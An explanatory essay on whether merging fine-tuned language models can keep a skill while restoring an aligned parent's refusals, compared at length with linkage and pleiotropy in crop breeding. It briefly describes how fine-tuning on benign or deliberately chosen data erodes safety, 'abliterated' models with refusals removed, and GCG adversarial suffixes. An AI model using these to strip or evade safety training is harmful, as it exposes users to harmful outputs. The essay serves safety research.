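# Whether safety and task skills can be separated when combining fine-tuned models

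## What does it mean to combine fine-tuned models and keep the safety of one?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (several billion in a typical open model) that the program multiplies and adds to turn an input into a prediction. Training sets these numbers in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model with a broad command of language. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, narrower set of examples, such as worked mathematics problems or medical questions, and changes the weights slightly.

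Safety training is largely fine-tuning too. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining such requests, until it refuses to give bomb-making instructions but still answers questions about baking. Here, "aligned" means only that a model has gone through this training. Research on merging mostly measures safety by counting refusals because they are easy to count, though refusing is only one part of behaving safely.

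The effect of safety training does not reliably survive further fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that safety could weaken even when the new training data were ordinary, useful examples, such as those in the public instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly. The choice of harmless examples matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that degraded safety by training on harmless examples selected because they resembled harmful ones, either in the model's internal representations or in the weight changes they induce. The paper itself pairs ordinary answers with harmless requests that an aligned model at first refuses, and examines when learning to comply with these requests spreads to harmful ones. So a developer who fine-tunes a safe chat model on mathematics may get a model that is better at mathematics but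 also answers harmful questions it used to decline.

The developer could run the safety training again, given the data and the computers for it. Merging takes less computation, because it makes one model from several by arithmetic on their weights, with little or no further training. The developer merges the specialist, the model fine-tuned for a skill, with the aligned parent, the model with the safety training, and hopes the result has the skill of one and the safety of the other. Plant breeders who cross two varieties also want to combine traits from each. They can separate traits that are inherited together because their genes are neighbours (linkage) far more easily than traits that a single gene produces (pleiotropy). Whether safety and skill are bound together in the weights in either of these ways is an empirical question.

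### Task vectors and the merge formula

The basic object in merging is the task vector, which Ilharco and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ₀ for the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for the weights after it. The task vector is the difference, taken weight by weight:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

It records everything that fine-tuning changed. To apply it, multiply it by a number λ, the merge coefficient, and add the result to the starting weights, which gives θ₀ + λτ. With λ = 1 this returns the fine-tuned model exactly, and with λ = 0.5 it stops halfway. A negative λ pushes the model away from the task, which is one way to remove an unwanted behaviour. For several fine-tunes of the same base, *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general form, in which each task vector has its own coefficient:

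θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Ilharco and colleagues found that summing task vectors produced models proficient in all the tasks, and sometimes better at them than the single-task fine-tunes. This was not guaranteed, because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, so adding two sets of weight changes need not add their effects. Task vectors combine without interfering when each one affects the model only on its own task's inputs, a property called weight disentanglement.

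The aligned parent's place in the formula depends on which model the specialist started from. If one team fine-tunes a raw base model for safety and another fine-tunes the same base for mathematics, there are two task vectors to add. Often, though, the specialist's makers start from a chat model that already has safety training. The aligned parent is then θ₀ itself and has no task vector, so merging it back into the specialist by simple interpolation is the same as scaling the skill's task vector by a λ below 1.

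All of this assumes a shared starting point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why. Anyone can reorder the internal units of a network, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained separately therefore have unrelated orderings, and averaging them mixes units that do different jobs. Fine-tuning from common weights keeps the units in correspondence. It also keeps the models close together, and closeness limits the damage. If a loss function (a measure of error, lower being better) is smooth, with its curvature bounded by a constant C, then the loss of the average of two models θ₁ and θ₂ obeys

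loss(average) ≤ ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] + (C/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The last term grows with the squared distance between the models, which is small when they are light fine-tunes of the same base model. *Model Merging* (2026) treats a shared base as a requirement, and all 27 models in one of its experiments are fine-tuned from Mistral-7B.

### How the standard methods differ

**Plain averaging** takes the mean of the parents' weights. For two parents, this is the merge formula with both coefficients set to 0.5. Weighted averages of two parents lie on the straight line between them.

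**SLERP**, or spherical linear interpolation, treats the weights of two models as vectors and merges them by choosing a point on the arc between them. If the vectors have equal length, every point on the arc keeps that length, while the midpoint of a straight line between them is shorter. Two lightly fine-tuned versions of the same base model have vectors that nearly coincide, so the arc and the line hardly differ over the whole set of weights.

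**Task arithmetic** uses the merge formula as it stands, with freely chosen coefficients. They need not sum to one, so the merged model can be further from the base model than either of the fine-tuned models.

**TIES** tries to reduce interference, which happens when the task vector added for one trait changes another trait of the merged model. An early guide to merging, co-written by Morrison for the newsletter *Interconnects* in 2024, quotes the two causes identified in the TIES paper: redundant small changes, and models changing the same weight in opposite directions. TIES resets the small changes to zero. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total change and averages only the changes with that sign.

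**DARE** randomly drops a share of the changes in each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90%, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten, so the expected change to every weight stays the same. The thinned vectors overlap less when added together. DARE prepares the vectors for merging, which users commonly do with task arithmetic or TIES.

A model with three weights is enough to show the differences. Suppose the specialist and the aligned parent both started from a base whose weights all equal 1.0. In this example, TIES keeps the two largest changes in each task vector and resets the third to zero.

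| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Specialist | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Aligned parent | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Specialist's task vector | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Aligned parent's task vector | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Merge by plain averaging | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Merge by task arithmetic, both λ = 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Merge by TIES, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

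On weight A, both parents have a higher value than the base model. Averaging gives 1.4, the mean of 1.6 and 1.2. Task arithmetic adds both changes in full and gives 1.8, which is higher than either parent. TIES averages the changes, +0.6 and +0.2, to get +0.4. On weight C, both changes are small, so TIES trims them and returns to the base value, while the other methods keep them.

The specialist lowered weight B by 0.4, and the aligned parent raised it by 0.8. Averaging and task arithmetic both compromise, giving 1.2 and 1.4. TIES keeps the sign of the larger change, so it discards the specialist's change and uses the aligned parent's value of 1.8. If weight B matters for refusing, this preserves the safety training on that weight, but only because the aligned parent's change was larger. With the sizes reversed, the same rule would have discarded the safety training there. None of these five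 methods uses information about what a weight does.

### Why people merge, and how often

Merging takes some arithmetic on the parents' weights and needs no training data. This matters especially for safety because developers who publish a model's weights often keep the safety-training examples private. Merging can run on consumer hardware, in some cases without a graphics processor. The merged model also takes no more computation to run than a single parent, whereas an ensemble (several models that run side by side and pool their answers) takes several times as much. In their guide, Morrison and a co-author attribute merging's popularity among hobbyists to its ease, since it takes a lot of trial and error but no large computing cluster.

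Merges are hard to count. Most people who publish open models do so on Hugging Face, a hosting platform that had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026 (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From the Best*). *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, but did not count merges separately. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) mapped which models descended from which as of 30 June 2025. Its graph of roughly 334,000 models included 13,028 merges, just under 4%, compared with 115,211 fine-tunes and 98,143 quantizations (copies stored at lower numerical precision). If merges made up the same share of the whole platform in February 2026, there would be about 100,000 of them. This is a loose extrapolation, because the graph covers only models with some record of their parentage, and about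 550,000 others had no metadata beyond a name.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, likewise found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. They compare ordinary fine-tuning to asexual reproduction and merging to sexual reproduction, since a merge has two or more parents. Still, Song and Zheng note that merged models have reached top places on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that merged language models had on average 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by downloads of their descendants. They add that this does not show that merging caused the difference, and people may well merge models that were already popular.

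The models available for merging vary widely. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used twelve public fine-tunes for each base model. The twelve for one small Llama model include a safety fine-tune, a model that evaluates offers from the TV programme *Shark Tank*, and an "abliterated" model, the community's term for one whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. People also merge models for reasons unrelated to safety, and may lose some safety in the process. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) combines a model from before alignment with its aligned successor to get more varied text. It cautions that the result may not fully retain the aligned model's safety, because the merge takes its higher layers from the unaligned base.

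### Measuring skill and safety

Testing whether safety and task skill can be separated requires at least one score for each. The usual test of mathematical skill is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems scored by the share of correct final answers. Two broader benchmarks, MMLU and IFEval, show whether a merge has damaged the model's general abilities. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from law to physics. IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and scores how often the model follows them.

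The main measure of safety is the harmful response rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it attack success rate. The prompts come from collections such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They stay fixed in a static test, while in an adaptive test the tester changes them in response to the model. One way to do this is with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. A low rate on a static test is weak evidence that the model would withstand a determined adversary.

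Safety evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model declines, typically because they look dangerous on the surface, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero but is useless. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for merged models called SkillSafe-Bench, warns that a merged model that has lost its capability may refuse everything and so appear safe. The benchmark therefore reports a capability score beside every safety score and compares safety only between merged models of similar capability.

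Results from *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) show why skill and safety scores should be read together. Across merges of all ten possible pairs of five models, MMLU scores stayed between 48.7% and 49.0%, while GSM8K scores ranged from 53.1% to 59.1% and the share of HarmBench prompts refused ranged from 80.6% to 88.4%. Someone who checked only MMLU would have thought the ten merged models were nearly identical. There was also no simple trade-off between skill and safety, since one of the two merges that tied for the best GSM8K score refused 85.6% of the harmful prompts, more than most of the others.

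### What would count as separation

A merge separates safety from skill if the merged model matches the specialist on the skill and the aligned parent on safety, each within a margin stated in advance. The first half of this standard, matching the specialist, is already common in the field. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) describes the ideal merged model as one that performs comparably to each single-task fine-tune. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) divides a merged model's accuracy by that of the single-task model. In its experiments on removing a task, the edited model must also keep at least 95% of its performance on a control task.

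A 95% rule can flatter a merge, though. Suppose that an aligned parent scores 70% on GSM8K and a specialist 80%. A merge at 76% has 95% of the specialist's score, but it has kept only six of the ten points that the specialist's training added. The fairer quantity is the share of the gain:

skill kept = (merge − aligned parent) / (specialist − aligned parent)

Safety has a matching expression in terms of the harmful response rate:

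safety recovered = (specialist − merge) / (specialist − aligned parent)

Both fractions equal 1 for a perfect merge. The specialist scores 1 on skill kept and 0 on safety recovered, and the aligned parent scores the reverse. Neither fraction means much when the parents barely differ on the trait it measures. Margins also have to allow for sampling error. With 100 harmful prompts and a true rate of 5%, chance routinely moves the measured rate by two percentage points in either direction.

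Testing a merge at only one coefficient can make a method look better than it is if the choice is lucky. Testing several coefficients gives a trade-off curve of skill against safety. SkillSafe-Bench specifies coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, across three base models and five kinds of skill. If the specialist was fine-tuned from the aligned parent, scaling the whole task vector by a coefficient λ moves the model from the parent at λ = 0 to the specialist at λ = 1. If the model gains most of the skill by λ = 0.6 and keeps its refusals until 0.8, some coefficient between the two gives both. If it loses refusals at the same rate as it gains the skill, no coefficient will help, and separation would need a method that treats some weights differently from others.

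To illustrate the possible outcomes with invented figures, suppose the aligned parent scores 60% on GSM8K with a harmful response rate of 2%, and the specialist scores 80% with a harmful response rate of 42%.

| Outcome | GSM8K | Harmful response rate | Skill kept | Safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-for-one exchange | 70% | 22% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Favourable trade-off | 76% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
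| Full separation, within 5% of each gap | 79% | 4% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In a one-for-one exchange, the two fractions add up to about 1, and any gain in safety comes with an equal loss of skill. This is a very weak standard, because someone who kept both parents and tossed a coin to decide which one answers each prompt would also get 70% and 22%, on average, without merging. The inequality for averaged models gives no stronger guarantee. Applied to a loss for mathematics and then to a loss for safety, it guarantees a result no worse than halfway between the parents on each, give or take the distance term. A merge can also do worse than the coin toss and damage both traits.

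A favourable trade-off is any result that is clearly better than the coin toss but still falls short of a parent on at least one trait. Such a merge may be well worth using, but it doesn't show whether the remaining loss comes from a crude method or from a real link between the traits. Whether a result counts as full separation depends on the margin, as the table's last row shows. A harmful response rate of 4% recovers 95% of the gap but is also twice the aligned parent's rate. That may be close enough for a hobbyist's mathematics model. A company with millions of users would have reason to set the margin in terms of harmful answers rather than the share of the gap recovered.

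## How do breeders separate a wanted trait from the unwanted ones that come with it?

Plant breeders also have to find out whether two traits are inseparable or whether their method has just failed to separate them. When they cross a high-yielding variety with a wild relative to gain disease resistance, the resistant plants often yield less. The resistance gene itself may reduce the yield, or other genes inherited with it may. More crossing will help only if other genes cause the loss.

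### Crossing over and map distance

A plant's genes lie in a fixed order along its chromosomes, long DNA molecules that come in pairs, one from each parent. Rice has twelve pairs. Many genes exist in more than one version, called alleles. When the plant makes egg or pollen cells, the two chromosomes of a pair line up, break at matching points and swap pieces, a process called crossing over. Each egg or pollen cell then receives one chromosome from every pair, usually a patchwork of the two the plant inherited. Genes on different chromosomes pass to the offspring independently, but neighbouring genes stay together unless a crossover falls between them.

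Geneticists measure the gap by how often that happens. Two points lie 1 centimorgan (cM) apart if, on average, one crossover falls between them in every hundred egg or pollen cells, and 100 cM make a Morgan. Two crossovers in the same gap cancel out, so the share of cells in which the two genes part company, r, rises more slowly than the distance. Wall (2005), in *Genomic contributions in livestock gene introgression programmes*, uses the standard conversion, which assumes that crossovers fall independently of one another:

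r = ½ (1 − e^(−2x))

Here x is the distance in Morgans. The recombination fraction r is 4.8% at 5 cM and 32% at 50 cM. It never exceeds 50%, the value for genes on different chromosomes.

The length of DNA in a centimorgan (cM) varies because crossovers are common in some regions and rare in others. Tourrette, Falque and Martin (2021), in *Enhancing backcross programs through increased recombination*, compared two positions on one chromosome of *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes turnip and Chinese cabbage. A million DNA letters spanned about 0.1 cM at one position and 7.3 cM at the other. Two genes the same physical distance apart can therefore be about seventy times harder to separate in one region than in another.

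### Backcrossing and linkage drag

To move a single trait into a good variety, breeders use repeated backcrossing. The donor parent supplies the wanted gene, and the recurrent parent is the good variety, which they want to keep otherwise unchanged. The first cross gives a hybrid with half its genes from each. The breeder crosses the hybrid with the recurrent parent, keeps the offspring that carry the wanted gene, crosses those with the recurrent parent again, and so on. Every round halves what is left of the donor, so after t backcrosses the expected share of the recurrent parent is

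1 − (1/2)^(t+1)

On average, offspring carry 75% of the genome of the parent they are repeatedly crossed with after one backcross, and 99.2% after six. In *Marker-assisted backcrossing*, a review of the method in rice, Hasan, Rafii and colleagues (2015) give six to eight backcrosses as the usual number.

The halving holds only for DNA that passes to the offspring independently of the wanted gene. The breeder discards every plant without that gene, and so unintentionally keeps the DNA next to it on the chromosome. If that DNA includes genes for unwanted traits, the plants inherit those traits too, which is called linkage drag.

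How much donor DNA remains follows from a short calculation. A point at distance x from the gene still belongs to the intact donor segment only if no crossover has fallen between the two in any of the t backcrosses, which has probability e^(−tx). Adding this up from the gene to the end of the chromosome, a distance L, gives the expected length of the segment on that side, in Morgans:

(1 − e^(−tL)) / t

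For a gene in the middle of a 100 cM chromosome, L is 0.5 on each side. The two formulas then give these figures:

| Backcrosses | Recurrent parent's share of unlinked DNA | Donor segment around the gene, both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 79 cM |
| 2 | 87.5% | 63 cM |
| 4 | 96.9% | 43 cM |
| 6 | 99.2% | 32 cM |
| 10 | 99.95% | 20 cM |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 10 cM |

The donor's share of the unlinked DNA shrinks exponentially, while the donor segment around the wanted gene shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of backcrosses. After six backcrosses the plant looks almost entirely like the recurrent parent, yet about a third of one chromosome, with many hundreds of genes, still comes from the donor. Stam and Zeven (1981), in *The theoretical proportion of the donor genome in near-isogenic lines of self-fertilizers*, also calculated a segment length of 32 cM. They concluded that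 when two lines supposedly differ in one gene, the difference between them may come from neighbouring genes.

*Effective Pollen-Fertility Restoration Is the Basis of Hybrid Rye Production* (Miedaner, Korzun and Wilde, 2022) estimates the length of the donor segment around a gene that breeders brought into modern rye from old Iranian and Argentinean material. The estimated average is about 45 cM after four backcrosses and 32 cM after six. These averages are calculated, not measured on rye plants.

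### Selecting with DNA markers

Breeders can do much better if they choose offspring by their DNA. A marker is a spot on the chromosome where a cheap laboratory test can detect a difference between the two parents. In marker-assisted selection, the breeder picks plants, often as seedlings, by markers near the wanted gene instead of by the trait itself. Hasan and colleagues describe three steps.

In foreground selection, breeders keep the plants that have the donor's marker at the target gene. This is most useful for a trait that is slow or expensive to test, or that shows only in adult plants. In recombinant selection, they then choose the carriers in which a crossover occurred close to the gene, so that the marker just beyond the crossover already comes from the recurrent parent. In background selection, they choose the plants with the most recurrent-parent DNA on the rest of the chromosomes.

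Background selection saves about one or two generations of backcrossing. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work by Hospital in which marker selection raised the recurrent parent's share of the genome to 92.2% after two backcrosses and 98.0% after three, compared with 87.5% and 93.7% without markers. This took 70 plants in the first generation, 100 in the second and 150 in the third.

Recombinant selection reduces linkage drag directly, and the number of plants matters most. If a marker lies 5 cM from the gene on one side, about 5% of carriers will have a crossover between the two. The chance that 90 carriers include at least one such plant is 1 − 0.95^90, or about 99%. Half the offspring of a backcross carry the gene, so the breeder has to raise and test about 180 seedlings, which is a modest number for rice.

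If crossovers within 5 cM on each side of the target are independent, only one carrier in 400 has both, and a 99% chance of finding one takes about 1,840 carriers, or some 3,700 seedlings. Breeders therefore usually work on one side per generation, which in this example takes 180 seedlings in each of two generations. *Updating the Genome of the Elite Rice Variety Kongyu131* describes a programme of this kind. From 152 plants of a fourth backcross, the breeders chose one with a crossover on one side of the target, then screened 960 of its self-pollinated offspring for a crossover on the other side.

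Using markers to select the wanted genes does not by itself remove linkage drag. In *Pseudo-backcrossing design for rapidly pyramiding multiple traits into a preferential rice variety*, Ruengphayak, Chaichumpoo and colleagues (2015) moved eight genes and gene regions into a high-yielding rice. They selected strictly for these targets, but not for the original variety's DNA elsewhere in the genome. Pieces of donor chromosome remained beside nearly every target. The finished lines resisted flooding, two diseases and an insect pest, but yielded 7–26% less than the variety they were meant to improve. Linkage drag may account for only part of the loss, because about a fifth of the lines' DNA still came from donors, much of it far from the targets.

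Selection can shorten the donor segment only if crossovers occur near the wanted gene. Tourrette and colleagues simulated a programme with 400 plants per generation, selecting the plant with the crossover closest to the gene on one side, then on the other side in the next generation. For a gene in the region where crossovers are rare (0.1 cM per million DNA letters), the donor segment was still 5.4 million letters long after two backcrosses. They also simulated two laboratory techniques that increase crossing over. One, which multiplies the rate everywhere, cut the segment to 3.5 million letters. The other, which adds crossovers mainly where they are normally scarce, cut it to 0.49 million, a reduction of about 90%. But for a gene in the region already rich in crossovers, the extra recombination made the programme less successful.

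### Genetic correlation, linkage and pleiotropy

Every plant's yield or height has an inherited part and a part due to soil, weather and luck. A genetic correlation is the correlation between the inherited parts of two traits across a population. If it is negative for resistance and yield, plants with genes for strong resistance tend also to have genes for low yield. Selecting on one trait will then move the other, and breeders call that movement the correlated response to selection. The textbook formula for the response in trait B after one generation of selection on trait A alone is

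response in B = i × h_A × h_B × r_G × σ_B

Here i is the intensity of selection (1.4 if the breeder keeps the best fifth), r_G is the genetic correlation and σ_B is the standard deviation of trait B. Each h is the square root of a heritability, the share of a trait's variation that plants pass on. If heritability is 0.5 for resistance and 0.25 for yield, and the genetic correlation is −0.5, keeping the most resistant fifth lowers yield by about a quarter of a standard deviation in one generation.

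Linkage and pleiotropy both produce genetic correlations, and data from a single generation are not enough to distinguish them. Under linkage, the donor happened to have an allele for resistance next to an allele for low yield. In a population that mates at random, recombination multiplies this association by (1 − r) each generation, where r is the recombination rate between the two genes, so for genes 5 cM apart half of it is gone after about 14 generations. Under pleiotropy, one gene affects both traits, so recombination does not reduce the association.

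One healthy line that breeds true for both wanted traits proves that the traits can be separated. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that they can't be. If two genes lie 0.1 cM apart, a breeder needs about 4,600 carriers for a 99% chance of seeing a crossover between them. A programme with a few hundred plants would very likely mistake them for one gene.

### Drought tolerance and height in rice

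Starting in the 1960s, Green Revolution breeders replaced tall traditional rice varieties with short ones that put more of their growth into grain and did not fall over when farmers added fertiliser. Most of the short varieties are short because they have a broken copy of a gene called *sd1*. They also do badly in drought. In *Drought susceptibility of modern rice varieties*, Vikram, Swamy and colleagues (2015) investigated whether the shortness itself was the cause.

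They worked with N22, a tall, drought-tolerant traditional variety, and three short modern ones, Swarna, IR64 and MTU1010. Earlier crosses had pointed to a stretch of chromosome 1, named *qDTY1.1*, where N22's DNA raised yield under drought. The same stretch contains *sd1*, and in two of the three crosses it accounted for around half of the variation in height. One possible explanation was that the working *sd1* gene made plants both tall and drought-tolerant, in which case breeders could not use this stretch to produce a short, tolerant plant. The other was that a separate gene for drought tolerance lay close to *sd1*.

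The researchers first tested for pleiotropy and found no significant effect, which is weak support for linkage. *Linkages and Interactions Analysis of Major Effect Drought Grain Yield QTLs* (Vikram, Swamy and colleagues, 2016) reports the figures for yield and height in this region. One of the four tests came close to significance, with a score of 2.4 against a threshold of 2.7.

Fine mapping gave much better evidence. The 2015 team compared lines from a backcross to Swarna that had the same version of *sd1* and the same flowering alleles and differed only at markers in the surrounding region, so *sd1* could not explain any difference in yield. Under drought, lines with N22's DNA just below *sd1* yielded over 1,000 kg per hectare more than lines with Swarna's DNA there. The drought effect therefore came from a location near *sd1*. The team narrowed that location to an interval between two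 markers but did not identify the gene.

A survey of 123 varieties supported the same conclusion. Versions of *sd1* were associated with height but not with yield under drought, and a few varieties were tall yet carried the drought-sensitive version of *qDTY1.1*.

Then the team looked for plants with crossovers on both sides of *sd1*, which would have Swarna's gene for shortness in the middle of a piece of N22's chromosome. They found three such lines that were about as short as Swarna and yielded significantly more in a severe drought. The 2016 study tested two lines of the same kind:

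| | Short recombinant lines | Swarna |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the drought trial | 70 and 75 cm | 75 cm |
| Yield in the drought trial | 2,475 and 2,440 kg/ha | 553 kg/ha |
| Yield under a rain shelter (very severe drought) | 386 and 383 kg/ha | 0 (did not flower) |
| Yield with enough water | 4,428 and 4,222 kg/ha | 4,778 kg/ha |

The gap in the last row was not statistically significant. The lines leave little doubt that height and drought tolerance can be separated, though another trait may still have come with the tolerance. The 2015 team's recombinants flowered earlier than Swarna in several seasons, and early flowering can help a plant escape a drought. The team started the drought about 30 days after transplanting to keep this effect small.

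The case also shows a correlated response over decades. Across eleven chromosome regions that affect yield in drought, traditional drought-tolerant varieties carried the tolerant version at 40% of the markers, compared with 21% in the earliest Green Revolution varieties and 16% in the latest. Breeders had unintentionally selected against the tolerant alleles when they rejected tall plants, very early plants and plants with lower yields under irrigation, because those alleles lay next to the genes for those traits.

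In wheat, *Sr26*, a gene for resistance to stem rust, came from a wild grass on a piece of chromosome that reduced yield by 9%. *The illusion of progress* (Kroupin, Yurkina and colleagues, 2026) reports that recombination removed this yield loss and that Australian farmers have grown varieties with the gene.

### Pleiotropy in barley, wheat and rye

Powdery mildew is a fungus that grows on the leaves of cereals and many other plants. Barley needs a working *Mlo* gene to be susceptible, and plants in which the gene is broken resist nearly all strains. *Novel CRISPR/Cas9-Derived mlo Alleles in Barley* (Eskildsen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists other effects of the broken gene: spontaneous death of leaf cells, loss of chlorophyll, early ageing of the leaves and greater susceptibility to several other fungi. This is pleiotropy in the strict sense, because the loss of one protein causes both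 the resistance and the damage.

Breeders can reduce a gene's unwanted effects even when pleiotropy links them to the wanted trait. Early mildew-resistant barley varieties, released between 1979 and 1986, often had spotted leaves and lower yields. Dreiseitl (2024), in *Mlo-Mediated Broad-Spectrum and Durable Resistance against Powdery Mildews*, reports that breeding has since reduced the penalty. Of the 23 spring barley varieties registered in the Czech Republic from 2021 to 2023, 22 carry the resistance, compared with one of eight in 1993–1995. Breeders selected plants without leaf spots, and so probably gathered alleles of other genes that soften the side effects. Some of the early penalty may also have been linkage drag, meaning harmful genes inherited along with the broken gene that gives resistance, from the Ethiopian landraces and laboratory mutants that supplied it.

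*Genome-edited powdery mildew resistance in wheat without growth penalties* (*Nature*, 2022) describes a mutant wheat that resists mildew but grows and yields normally. The mutant lacks a stretch of 304,000 DNA letters at one of wheat's three *MLO* genes. This deletion changes how the surrounding DNA is packed, which switches on a nearby gene, *TaTMT3B*, in tissues where it is normally inactive. That gene makes a protein that moves sugar within the cell, and its activity offsets the growth penalty that otherwise comes with this resistance.

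Caixia Gao, who co-led the work, told CRISPR Medicine News that edited elite varieties showed full resistance and no growth penalty in the greenhouse and at two field sites (*Multiplex CRISPR Could be Universal Path for Resistance to Major Plant Disease*). The team found the mutant by accident and took nearly eight years to explain it. When they recreated the change by editing around 6,000 wheat embryos, six of the resulting plants had both the deletion and complete disruption of all three *MLO* genes. The method depends on the two genes lying close together in wheat, so other crops will need a different way of switching on the sugar gene.

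The researchers in this case added a second change that cancelled the gene's harmful effect, rather than separating its two effects. This is an example of epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on which other genes are present. Epistasis gives breeders a way around pleiotropy, but only if a compensating gene exists and someone finds it. Fixing one side effect also may not fix the others. *Genome editing in cereal crops*, a review of edited wheat, barley and other grains, describes another wheat line with all three *MLO* genes disabled. Its leaves did not age early, but a comparison with partly resistant mutants found that stronger mildew resistance was associated with greater susceptibility to wheat blast, another fungal disease.

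How strong the side effects are also depends on the species and the exact mutation. *Integrated Multi-Omics Analysis of the Response of Lycium barbarum 'Ningqi-1'*, a study of goji plants, reports that tomato plants without the corresponding gene resist mildew with no obvious loss of growth. Eskildsen and colleagues made five new barley mutants, all resistant, and saw no dead patches on the leaves seven days after infection. Seven days is too short to measure the effect on yield, however, and low yield made the early varieties unpopular.

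Rye is a less certain case. The imported genes that Miedaner and colleagues review restore pollen production in hybrid rye, which protects the crop against ergot, a poisonous fungus. They also come with taller plants and lower yields. The expected donor segment of 32 cM or more points to linkage drag, but Miedaner and colleagues think pleiotropy is more likely, because these effects persist after many more backcrosses and appear whichever Iranian or Argentinean source the gene came from. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Several of these genes map to the same part of the same chromosome, so a harmful gene nearby, shared by all the sources, would produce much the same pattern. In one set of seven comparisons, the yield loss ranged from about 100 to 1,000 kg per hectare, which suggests that the rest of the genome matters too. A short-strawed, high-yielding recombinant would settle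 the question, as one did in rice.

### Traits with many small genes

Marker-assisted selection works best when one gene has a large effect. It works poorly for traits like yield, which typically depends on hundreds or thousands of genes with tiny effects. A field trial of ordinary size cannot distinguish most of these effects from noise, so the breeder doesn't know which markers to select. Even with a perfect list, combining the alleles soon becomes impractical, because half the offspring of a backcross carry any one donor allele, but only about one in a thousand carries ten unlinked alleles, and one in a million carries twenty. Trimming a donor segment can also weaken the wanted trait if several genes in the segment contribute to it.

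Genomic selection dispenses with the list. The breeder measures the trait in a training population, reads thousands of markers across all the chromosomes of the same plants, and estimates an effect for every marker at once. A new plant's predicted value is the sum

predicted value = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₙβₙ

where x is the number of copies of an allele that the plant carries at a marker (0, 1 or 2) and β is that marker's estimated effect. There are usually far more markers than plants, so an ordinary regression would have no unique solution. The usual methods shrink the estimates towards zero, which spreads the credit for a trait over many markers. No single β is reliable, but the sum can still rank seedlings well enough to choose parents without waiting for a field trial.

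*Benefit of Introgression Depends on Level of Genetic Trait Variation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) simulated this for barley. The simulation brought in outside lines with ten large-effect genes for disease resistance and let about 990 small-effect ones vary as well. Each plant's score combined its predicted resistance and predicted yield. No gene affected both traits, so pleiotropy could not cause a trade-off, but yield still suffered. When the breeding population already had most of the small-effect resistance alleles, the new lines improved resistance further, but yield stayed lower through all the later cycles. When those alleles were less common, the yield loss appeared early and then faded. Most strategies that spread the large-effect resistance genes faster still lost some yield. Linkage alone can therefore sustain a trade-off for many generations, even when the breeder selects on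 both traits and has markers across the genome.

### Where the comparison with merging holds, and where it fails

Bringing a skill into a safe model resembles bringing a gene into a good variety. The specialist is the donor, and the aligned parent is the recurrent parent, whose behaviour should otherwise stay as it is. Gilestro has even run experiments on merging as a form of recombination. Most of the breeding terms have a rough counterpart:

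| Breeding | Merging |
|---|---|
| Donor parent | Specialist |
| Recurrent parent | Aligned parent |
| Backcross | Merging the result with the aligned parent again |
| Linkage drag | Loss of safety from weight changes that the skill does not need |
| Pleiotropy | The same weight changes produce the skill and the loss of safety |
| Epistasis | The effect of one weight change depends on the others |
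| Correlated response | Change in the harmful response rate when someone picks merges by skill alone |
| Marker | A measurement on the weights that predicts a trait without a test of behaviour |
| Recombinant selection | Merging only selected layers or weights |
| Genomic selection | Predicting a merge's scores from many coefficients at once |
| Field trial | Tests of skill, harmful responses and over-refusal |

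The same reasoning applies to merged models as to rice. If a table of models shows that more skill goes with less safety, that is a correlation, and either kind of bond could produce it. A single merged model that meets the standard for full separation would show that safety and skill can be separated for those parents, but even a hundred failed merges would not rule out a better choice of weights.

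Merging models differs mechanically from breeding. Genetic linkage exists because genes sit in a row on a chromosome and crossovers are rare. The units within a network's layer have no fixed order, so there is no map distance between two weights, and neighbouring weights don't have to be copied together. Someone merging two models can copy any subset of the changes, down to a single weight. A breeder may know exactly which piece of chromosome to remove and still wait years for the right crossover, whereas someone merging models can make any cut immediately but has difficulty knowing which one to make. "Linkage" between safety and skill can then only mean that different weight changes produce them and that the merging method copies both.

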